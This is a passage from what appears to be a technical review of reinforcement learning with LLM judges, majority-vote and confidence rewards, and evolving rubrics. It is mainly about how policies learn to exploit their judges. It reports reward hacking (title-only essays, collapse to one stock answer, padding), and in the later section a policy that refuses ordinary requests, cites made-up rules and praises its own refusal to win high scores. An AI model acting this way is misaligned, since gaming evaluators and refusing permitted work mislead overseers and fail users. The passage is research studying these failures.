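| Ordinary code | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Critic that updates with the policy | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Frozen critic | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

Both critics caught every violation, but about 6% of their flags were mistaken. Li and Shi call this a false-positive rate, where a false positive means penalising acceptable behaviour rather than crediting a wrong answer. They conclude that the mistaken flags, not the updating, caused the failure. This is a reasonable inference because the code penalised the same violations in the same way, but they did not vary the error rate to test whether a more precise critic would have worked. The code was also unreliable. Its mean of 0.33 and standard deviation of 0.47 across three seeds are what would result if one seed always succeeded and two never did.

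The two papers are compatible because freezing keeps a judge from getting worse but doesn't correct the errors it already has. Zhu and colleagues' judge was good enough at the start to improve the policy, and updating then made the judge worse, so freezing preserved a useful judge. Li and Shi report the same detection accuracy for the updating critic as for the frozen one, which suggests that updating had not made the critic worse and freezing had no damage to prevent.

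The form of the reward may partly explain why a critic with 94% precision failed when a judge with 84.8% fidelity succeeded. Zhu and colleagues' policy already gave acceptable answers nine times in ten and learned from comparisons between them. Li and Shi's agent seldom succeeded and learned mainly from penalties, and they show elsewhere that penalties alone can teach an agent to avoid acting. No experiment has tried both kinds of reward on the same task.

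In another of Li and Shi's experiments on airline customer service, a self-critic predicted failed attempts much better than coded rules did. When the self-critic was used as the training reward, the agent's score fell from 0.01 to zero, while rewarding the outcome raised the score from 0.09 to 0.50. A model may therefore be useful for finding failures offline and still be a poor source of reward.

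An intermediate option is to update the judge less often than the policy. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) tested this with tiny networks that write sequences of four symbols. Only 4,096 sequences are possible, so Sarr could calculate the policy's true quality exactly. True quality ended at 1.59 when the judge updated continually, 1.61 when it stayed frozen and 1.91 when it updated once for every ten policy updates. The frozen judge agreed with true quality much better than the continually updated one, but this barely improved the policy. It is unknown whether the same schedule would help a language model.

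### New instructions for the same judge

A developer can also revise a judge by changing its instructions without changing its weights. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Meta Policy Optimization. A Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters wrote essays, and a much larger Qwen model scored them against a rubric. Every ten batches, a third model, the meta-judge, read a sample of essays with their scores, looked for scoring mistakes and loopholes, and rewrote the rubric. The rubric changed 40 times in one run.

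In one comparison run, a judge with 72 billion parameters scored essays using a fixed rubric written by experts. The policy learned to submit a title with no essay, and the judge often gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeats with the same random seed also failed. When GPT-4o compared the finished policies' essays, the fixed-rubric policy earned an Elo rating of 706, below the untrained model's 889. The policy trained with the evolving rubric earned 1,244.

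A fixed rubric sometimes worked. A simpler one with the same judge led to a rating of 1,111, and the expert rubric worked well with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Policies trained with the evolving rubric also exploited the judge at times, by producing bare titles, very short answers or text in Chinese, but the meta-judge detected this and revised the rubric. The same essays received lower scores under later rubrics than under early ones. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, by contrast, the judge became more lenient as its own weights were trained.

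The essay ratings depend on GPT-4o's preferences. Kim and colleagues also trained policies to reason about real moral dilemmas and compared their conclusions with an online community's verdicts, which played no part in the reward. Agreement was 68.6% with the evolving rubric and 63.8% with the initial rubric held fixed. Such evidence about a question of values is rare, but one verdict is more common than the other in that dataset, so a policy can gain some agreement just by choosing it more often. On competition mathematics, the scores were 50.4% with the evolving rubric and 48.8% with the fixed one, and half of the rewards came from matching the answer key.

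The meta-judge, judge and policy were all Qwen models. A meta-judge can fix only the loopholes it detects, so a weakness that Qwen models share could remain after every revision.

### Rubrics that change around a frozen judge

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, trained the rubric writer instead of prompting it. One Qwen model with 8 billion parameters both answered questions and wrote a rubric for each, and a frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored the answers. Training alternated between the two tasks every 50 steps. A rubric $r$ earned most of its reward from the margin

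$$J(r, a^+) - J(r, a^-),$$

where $J$ is the frozen judge's score, $a^+$ is the answer that should win and $a^-$ the one that should lose.

In the main version, the policy's current answer counted as better than one it had written earlier. No person or answer key decided which answer should win. The rubric writer therefore learned criteria that favoured whatever the policy had recently begun to do. That sharpens the reward if the policy is improving, but if the policy has started to exploit the judge, the rubric writer would learn to reward the exploit.

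The loop did well on tasks with answer keys. When the rubrics kept evolving, the policy averaged 69.3% over 12 tests, about a point above the 68.3% it averaged when the researchers trained the rubric writer first and then froze it. With rubrics from GPT-4.1, it averaged 66.7%. But on AlpacaEval, the one test of open-ended answers, the policy trained with evolving rubrics scored 42.2%, below the 45.9% reached with rubrics from an untrained copy of the same model.

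In Li and colleagues' comparison, the kind of reward seems to have mattered more than whether it kept changing. A conventional reward model, trained to give a single score, picked the better answer far more often on a standard benchmark but produced the weakest policy, at 59.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the weak policy to standards that cannot adapt, but their frozen rubric writer couldn't adapt either, and its policy did almost as well as the one trained with evolving rubrics.

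Using separate models for the policy and the rubric writer also gave 69.3%, so sharing weights did no visible harm. This is probably because the frozen model still issued the verdicts, and policy updates could not make it more lenient. Sharing may still do harm that does not show in this average. In mathematics, the trained writer often put the expected answer into the rubric and gave most of the weight to matching it. This resembles commit-first judging and has the same weakness when the writer and the policy make the same mistakes.

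Evolving rubrics can also stop distinguishing between answers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained a model with the EvoLM method for 1,000 steps. For the first 800, every answer received the same score in 27% to 32% of groups, so those groups provided no training signal for GRPO. The share had reached 44% by the end, and average accuracy had barely changed since step 500. Their alternative revises the rubrics when scores cluster near the maximum, using questions on which varied answers received nearly the same score. The policy averaged 73.0% on eight tests, compared with 71.3% under EvoLM's fixed schedule.

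This repair makes the judge more decisive without checking whether it is right. The writer earns reward for widening the score gap between two answers while keeping the order the old rubric gave them, so a mistaken preference would grow stronger. If the old scores were tied, a fixed rule decides which answer ranks higher. The benchmark gains suggest that this order was usually good enough on these tasks.

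*HarnessRL* (2026) adds a check before accepting a rubric revision, because a higher reward could mean the new rubric is laxer rather than better. When a revision targets a criterion that doesn't reflect quality, a separate critic accepts it only if it lowers the scores of answers already on record.

### Reward models that keep learning

The same choice arises for a separate reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that updates the reward model at every training step on the policy's latest answers, then uses the new scores to train the policy. This keeps the reward model up to date, but the updates are self-supervised, so the new scores are not necessarily more accurate.

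Other methods control what the reward model learns. For questions about long documents, *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains the reward model only on judgments consistent with the outcome, to keep its supervision from deteriorating. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give the policy low scores while the policy is trained to earn high ones. This counters overestimation, but too much pessimism gives good policies low scores, and a constantly changing reward makes training harder to stabilize.

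Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, kept the reward model and added penalties. Periodically during training, a language model read the policy's answers and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and a judge applied them to every new answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With the penalties, the policy could train for longer and ended up better. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits already found.

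## Do rewards for agreement or confidence avoid the problem?

Most of the judges described so far read an answer and give a verdict, which a policy can learn to sway. Rewards for agreement or confidence replace that verdict with a measure of the policy's own outputs. They credit an answer for matching the most common final result among the policy's samples, or for having a high probability under the policy. Well-presented reasoning that hides an error gains nothing from a vote, because the vote compares only final results. But the reward still comes from the policy, which can raise it by producing the same result more consistently without becoming more accurate.

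### What a vote rewards

Suppose a policy answers two questions eight times each. On one, five samples give the correct answer, two share a wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. On the other, five share a wrong answer, two are correct, and one gives a different wrong answer. The table shows the weight that GRPO puts on each answer. A positive weight makes the answer more likely.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
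|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Weight on a correct answer, using the vote | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Weight on a correct answer, using an answer key | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Weight on the most common wrong answer, using the vote | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Weight on the most common wrong answer, using an answer key | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Rewarding agreement with the majority vote produces the same update as using the answer key when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, it makes the common error more likely and the correct answer less likely. On one such question, the pass rate under the vote is 62.5%, while accuracy is 25%.

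A correct answer can win with less than half the samples if the wrong answers are scattered. Had the six wrong samples all differed, the two correct ones would have been the largest group. Taking more samples helps only if the policy already favours the right answer. For a question with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a vote of $m$ samples differs from the policy's overall preference with probability at most

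$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of the correct answer. If $\rho$ is 0.3, a vote of 64 samples picks the correct answer at most 0.6% of the time, so the extra samples only make the wrong label more certain.

The share of rewards assigned correctly can hide this problem, because wrong answers outside the largest group correctly receive zero. *TRUER* (2026) reports that late in one mathematics run, 82% of the reward errors were false positives.

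### From matching the answer key to one stock answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* calls its version of the agreement reward Self-Rewarded Training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with 32 samples per question, and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. Accuracy peaked at about double its starting level on each of three training sets. On two of them, the peak matched the accuracy from training on true answers.

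The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. By step 1,200, the model was writing incoherent text followed by the final answer 1, whatever the question. Training on one of the easier sets also led to collapse after more than two passes through the data.

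Some early gains in such experiments probably come from the model learning to present its answer properly. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* trained a model on true answers, and the share of the model's responses with a readable final result rose from 67% to 84% in eight steps. A response without a readable result also gets no reward under a vote, so training with votes can produce the same improvement.

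The collapse follows from what the reward measures. With many samples, the average reward for a question is close to the probability of the policy's most common answer,

$$\max_a \, p(a),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the samples agree. A policy that solves every problem earns this maximum, and so does one that answers 1 to everything. The stock answer needs only one rule, which also works on questions the policy has never seen, so it may be easier to learn than hard mathematics. Once all the samples agree, the reward gives the policy no reason to change. The science run in which Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to every problem ended in the same state.

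Small training sets seem to prevent this. When Self-Rewarded Training used only the 30 problems from a 2024 competition, the model settled on one answer per problem and then stopped changing, without losing accuracy. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 DAPO problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They suspect that the model can fit a few problems with local changes, whereas fitting many problems alters its general behaviour. This makes the method more suitable for adapting a model to a fixed set of questions than for open-ended training.

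### Sharpening

He and colleagues describe what these rewards do as sharpening, meaning that probability concentrates on answers the policy already prefers. Suppose the majority answer has probability $p$. If the researchers fixed that answer as the label and trained to the optimum with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the odds on it would change to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

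If $e^{1/\beta}$ were 2, an answer with a probability of 40% would rise to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. A real training step achieves only part of each increase. As long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

In one test, a model was trained separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened the original preference.

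The winner is not always the answer that was ahead at the start. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied multiple-choice questions on which two answers begin almost level. Chance differences in the first few votes can put either ahead, after which the reward widens the lead. In the simplest version of their model, the runner-up wins with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

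$$\frac{\text{initial gap}}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. Smaller steps therefore reduce the role of luck, but they do so by favouring the initial leader, right or wrong. In a real network, training one answer also shifts the others, and their full formula corrects for this. In runs that continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached the point where one answer had a probability of 95%, and no other answer ever overtook it.

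Confidence rewards also sharpen, and they have additional faults. He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, and all five raised accuracy at first and later lowered it. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Training degraded more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions for each next word are from uniform. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

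### What the guarantees guarantee

The stabilising effect described in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* rests on a theorem about one confidence reward, $\log \pi_t(y)$, the log-probability of the answer under the current policy. (*Self-Rewarding Language Models* used prompted scores instead, so the theorem does not describe that loop.) After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

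$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + r^{T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{cn}}}.$$

The number $\kappa_0$ is large when the initial model is unsure of its answers, and its effect shrinks exponentially with more rounds because $r$ is less than 1. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the next. The theorem assumes both stay above zero throughout training, which a developer cannot know in advance. It also assumes the model can represent the best policy for the reward. For a long written solution, even the most likely exact wording has a tiny probability, so $c$ is tiny and the bound is very loose.

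The bound applies to how concentrated the policy's answers are, not to whether they are correct, because neither the reward nor the theorem refers to the true answers. A policy that answers 0 to every question with complete certainty would satisfy the bound.

### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains that training on votes can correct a wrong majority because each update combines a whole batch of questions, rather than only strengthening existing preferences one question at a time. For each of five Qwen and Llama models, the researchers computed two updates from the same sampled answers, one using votes and one using the answer key. The cosine between two updates is 1 when they point the same way. After correction for sampling noise, it was 1.00 to 1.01 for every model, which is 1 within error.

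The vote-based update equals the key-based update plus an error from each question whose majority answer is wrong. If these errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The useful parts of the update share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. Going from 64 questions to 256 therefore halves the relative error. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label also accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the vote-based update still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of them.

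The cancellation depends on the errors being unrelated. When the researchers flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, the cosine stayed at 1. When they flipped the same share by a common rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. A self-certainty reward gave a cosine of 0.90, because it favours the same kind of answer on every question.

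He and colleagues found a similar effect with 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The policy became certain of its wrong answers to those problems, yet improved on competition problems outside the training set.

However, similar updates did not produce equally good models. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions with either majority votes or the answer key, then tested it on 500 problems. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the key. But the accuracy of a 64-sample majority rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with the key. Training on votes mostly brought single answers closer to the accuracy the model could already reach by majority vote.

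These runs lasted only 26 steps, far fewer than Self-Rewarded Training took to collapse. The errors were also not fully independent from step to step, and they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. The explanation therefore accounts for early gains but gives no reason to expect that longer training will avoid collapse. A stock answer introduces the same error on every question, so a large batch doesn't cancel it.

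### Which models benefit

Whether majority voting works as a reward depends heavily on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compares Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. The researchers removed questions that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts, then trained on 1,024 of the rest. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

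A separate experiment suggests that wrong labels are not the whole reason. The researchers replaced some correct answers with each model's own most frequent wrong answer and kept these labels fixed. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama got worse at 50%. A vote can produce similar wrong labels, but training the policy also changes those labels, which can make agreement easier.

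The researchers attribute the difference between models to faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not justify them, as rated by another language model. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 43,500 worked solutions with detailed reasoning. The model then improved when majority voting supplied the reward, and it improved more if it had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not help the model improve with the voting reward. Agreement is a better reward for a model that already reasons well, but the fine-tuning that helped Llama relied on solutions checked against known answers.

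He and colleagues likewise found that the time to collapse varied widely between models, from 14 to 195 steps across seven models trained with settings chosen to speed up collapse. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers. They propose the number of steps before collapse as a test for choosing a model that takes little compute. They say the test needs no labels, although their definition of collapse compares the rewards with true ones.

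### Separating the labels from the policy

Taking the votes from a model that the current update does not change can slow the collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports that training on stored votes from the original model stabilised the run and gave results comparable to the ordinary method. Training on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by how strongly the original model's samples agreed, also prevented collapse over three passes through the data. Early stopping works too, but finding the performance peak requires some true labels.

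Fixed votes weaken the useful part of the update. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that after 20 steps, the original model's votes delivered only 63% of that part, compared with 98% for the current model's votes, even though the two sets of votes were right about equally often (33% and 35% of the time).

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried two ways of keeping the labels current but harder to exploit. In version I, a larger model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to the rephrased question serves as the label for the original, and vice versa. In version II, the votes come from a teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the policy. At each step, the teacher's weights become a weighted average of their old values and the policy's, with the old values counting for 99% at first and 99.99% by the end. Version III combines the two.

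The table shows accuracy after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. MATH500 and AMC are sets of competition-style mathematics problems.

| | Qwen3-4B-Base: MATH500 | Qwen3-4B-Base: AMC | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 21.1% | 39.2% | 10.5% |
| Answer key | 83.6% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 25.9% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 35.4% | 42.4% | 17.3% |
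| Majority vote | 73.4% | 40.8% | 42.8% | 17.6% |
| Co-rewarding I | 73.8% | 43.8% | 46.0% | 20.9% |
| Co-rewarding II | 77.8% | 48.5% | 49.8% | 19.7% |
| Co-rewarding III | 79.2% | 49.0% | 48.6% | 21.8% |

Version I was stable on an easier training set but still collapsed on DAPO. Rewording a question doesn't prevent a stock answer, since a policy that answers 1 to everything also answers 1 to the reworded version. Version II stayed stable on both sets. When Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher, Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 80.6% to 78.0% on MATH500 and from 54.4% to 51.7% on AMC, so slow updating was better than none. But the teacher still follows the policy, and the reported runs last only about 300 steps. If the policy drifted toward a stock answer slowly enough, the teacher could drift with it.

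Other methods change what counts as agreement. *CoRE* (2026) also considers how closely the solutions behind each answer resemble one another, so an answer with fewer solutions can win. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, reward solutions whose intermediate steps point to their own final answer more than to the alternatives, because they found this pattern more often in correct solutions. A small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% when trained with an answer key. However, the alternatives come from the policy's other samples, so if every sample gives the same answer, there is nothing to compare it with and the consistency score is perfect. A bonus for unlikely steps discourages uniform answers but does not check whether the answer is right.

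### Answers that cannot vote

All of this evidence comes from questions with short, checkable answers. Like commit-first judging, voting needs answers that can match, which rules out most essays. It could be used on a moral question with a few fixed options, but it would only strengthen the opinion the model already gives most often. Confidence rewards can be applied to any text, but several of them failed fastest on mathematics. The brevity and repetition they encouraged would be just as easy to produce in an essay.

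When answers are easy to check, rewarding a model based on its own verdict can work better than rewarding its confidence. He and colleagues trained small Qwen models on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Simonds and colleagues also used. Models that judged whether their own solutions reached the target became more accurate than models trained on a confidence reward. The judge's accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit it, but then recovered while the true score kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, but a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

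## Does a stronger judge prevent exploitation?

When a model checks its own Countdown solutions, the judge is no more capable than the policy, but the loop can still work because checking is easy. Where checking is hard, the obvious remedy is a stronger judge. Whether that helps depends on what "stronger" means, because it can refer to three properties that often don't occur together.

General capability is a model's performance across many tasks. Developers raise it by making the model larger, training it longer or letting it reason before it answers. Solving skill is the share of the graded questions that the judge would answer correctly on its own. Accuracy on current answers, like Zhu and colleagues' fidelity, is the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct for the answers the policy is writing at that point in training.

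A judge affects the reward only through how accurately it grades the current answers. General capability and skill at solving the task help only as much as they improve that accuracy, and sometimes they don't improve it. Gozel's more capable judge was worse at solving the interval task, and Zhou's judge accepted wrong answers to questions it could solve.

### The generation–verification gap

A self-judge has no capability gap over its policy, so it can only help if the model recognises good answers better than it produces them. For tasks with right and wrong answers, this generation–verification gap has a simple measure. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the judge's true-positive rate and $f$ its false-positive rate. If a developer keeps only the answers that the judge accepts, the share of correct ones rises from $a$ to

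$$\frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}.$$

The gap is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy $a$. If accuracy is 50%, the true-positive rate $t$ is 90% and the false-positive rate $f$ is 30%, then 75% of accepted answers are correct and the gap is 25 points. The gap is positive only when $t$ is greater than $f$. The same condition applies to reinforcement learning, because a correct answer earns an average reward of $t$ and a wrong one earns $f$.

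A judge can keep $t$ above $f$ when answers are easier to check than to produce, as when it checks a proposed integral by differentiating it, or when it has knowledge the policy lacks. A separate, stronger judge may have both advantages, but a self-judge has only the first. It can increase that advantage by using more computation to judge an answer than the policy used to produce it, as Zhou's commit-first judge did.

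Training can eliminate the gap. If the policy in the example learned to write wrong answers that passed 90% of the time, only half of the accepted answers would be correct. The judge's verdicts would then no longer help separate correct answers from wrong ones, even though the judge had lost no knowledge. At the accuracy and false-positive rate reached in Zhou's main experiment, the gap would have been less than two points even if the judge had accepted every correct answer.

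In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested a setup with no capability gap between judge and policy. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct was both the judge and the policy's starting point. The policy had to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation, a task without right answers. The judge rated each prediction for similarity in meaning to the person's actual reply and for including all the relevant information. It had access to that reply and the policy did not, which should have made judging easier.

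The judge's scores rose steadily, but the predictions got worse. In a blind comparison on 100 conversations, two annotators chose between the real line and a model's line. They preferred the untrained model's line 36.5% of the time and never preferred one from a policy trained on the judge's scores. Those policies produced wordy, overeager lines with needless affirmations and side details. When Gandhi and colleagues instead trained the model without the judge, directly raising the probability it gave the real lines, annotators chose its lines between 47% and 50% of the time. The real lines evidently contained enough information to teach the task, but the judge's scores left out most of it.

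Letting the policy reason before responding raised its final score from about 1.4 to about 1.8 out of 2, but made it much worse at predicting the real lines, as measured by the probability it gave them. The extra reasoning seems to have helped the policy satisfy the judge rather than do the task better. The experiment did not include a larger judge. The criteria were partly at fault because they rewarded including information and did not penalise padding, so a more capable judge applying the same two criteria might have made the same mistake.

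### Larger judges and judges that reason

Several experiments suggest that stronger judges help. Gao and colleagues' larger proxies gave a later and higher peak, and false credits stayed roughly level when Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B. Researchers at Google DeepMind also saw faster exploitation of a judge they had weakened. But in the essay experiments with evolving rubrics, training with the fixed expert rubric failed under a 72-billion-parameter judge and worked under a 32-billion-parameter one.

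Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, varied judge size and reasoning more systematically, on general instructions with no answer key. As in the similar design of Gao and colleagues, they used a reference judge whose verdicts counted as correct, in this case the large open model gpt-oss-120b. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

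When judges did not reason, policies trained with larger judges generally reached a higher peak score from the reference judge, and that score declined later, but every policy ended up exploiting its judge. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them while their scores from the reference judge fell. A KL penalty did not prevent this.

The reference judge's scores kept rising for policies trained by the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Policies trained by a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters eventually declined, though less severely than those trained by a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

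A standard test of the judges would not have predicted these results. The test measures their agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The next table compares these scores with what happened in training.

| Judge used in training | Agreement on fixed answers | Policy's score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
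| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning, without learning from the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning briefly (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Suffered severe exploitation |
| 8B, reasoning moderately (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below the full-length version |
| 4B, reasoning at length | 85.9 | Kept rising |
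| 8B, reasoning at length (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but only training with the smaller judge produced policies that the reference judge scored highly. Adding rubrics gave the larger judge the highest agreement in the table but did not stop the decline in the reference judge's scores. The test measured agreement on a fixed set of answers from other models, so it did not cover the unusual answers that a policy writes after hundreds of training steps.

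### A weak policy that fooled strong judges

The reasoning judges succeeded by the standard Liu and colleagues had set. But when the researchers read the answers, they found more than 100 examples in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had refused an ordinary request, cited a made-up rule against it, and added text that praised the refusal. The reference judge gave these answers high marks, although a person who read a handful would have seen that they were useless.

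Other strong judges made the same mistake. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the policy scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained by a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, nearly matching o3 on both. It often added requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

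A policy can therefore get undeserved high scores from judges much more capable than itself. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor GPT-4.1 supplied its reward, and it was far weaker than both at writing and reasoning, but it had more than a million scored attempts. A judge scores each answer separately and doesn't learn from earlier ones, while training reinforces whatever scored well. The policy only has to find, by chance, one kind of answer that the judge scores too highly, and this can happen even when the judge is much more capable.

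The trick probably carried over to the large reference judge because of how the small judges were trained. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the reference judge's written reasoning, policies learned to fool those judges but not the reference judge. Learning from the written reasoning made the small judges imitate the large one more closely, and they may have picked up its weaknesses too, so that exploits that worked on them also worked on the large judge. GPT-4.1 took no part in that training, so different models share at least some of the weakness, as they did when larger judges accepted wrong answers from Zhou's self-trained policy.

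The judges' instructions already prohibited such answers, because the researchers had seen similar ones in preliminary runs. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this tactic, but it still worked on that judge.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a policy directly against the same model, gpt-oss-120b, without seeing false credits grow. This may be because their judge checked one criterion at a time, which leaves less room for claims about an answer's overall quality to sway it. Run length may also matter, since Liu and colleagues' policies needed at least 700 steps before their scores rose sharply. No experiment has tested either explanation. Liu and colleagues also did not train a policy directly against gpt-oss-120b, so their results do not show how quickly a policy would learn the trick if that model supplied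 the reward.

The result also weakens the evidence from outside graders, since the score from a stronger model rose because of an error it shared with the training judge. A falling score from a stronger judge is still good evidence of exploitation, but a rising score needs confirmation from human graders or an answer key.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines which flaws matter in judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Even with the correct answer available, such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a mere statement that the answer is correct.

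A pattern like this can spread only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, produces the pattern with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $\text{FPR}$, then

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

is the number of times per step that training is expected to reward the pattern. In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy had two flawed patterns to choose from.

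| | Appeal to "advanced algorithms" | Appeal to unspecified theorems |
|---|---|---|
| How often the policy wrote it | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| How often the judge accepted it | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 |
| Outcome | Exploited from step 60 | Never exploited |

An audit of the judge alone would have pointed to the appeal to theorems. But the policy wrote it so rarely that the other pattern earned rewards more than twice as fast and displaced it.

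The main experiment had 36 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and seven judges. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that followed it and passed the judge despite being wrong had risen by at least five points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest production rate in only 2. In six further runs, including the one in the table, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, and the prediction based on exposure was again correct every time.

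Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Across the main runs, the starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, as if a pattern had to be rewarded a certain number of times before it spread. That is step 85 at an exposure of 3.3 and step 2,800 at 0.1, which is past the end of most training runs in these experiments. A judge can therefore have a glaring flaw that causes no trouble for a long time because the policy rarely triggers it. This is consistent with the rubric experiments, where two planted biases went unexploited.

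Later exploitation depends more on the judge. In six runs, the model exploited a second pattern after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once the leading pattern fills most of the answers to a question, GRPO compares other answers with it, so another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it more reliably.

Fixing one flaw may delay exploitation only briefly. In two repeat runs, a simple rule rejected the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

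### When the more accurate judge is the worse one

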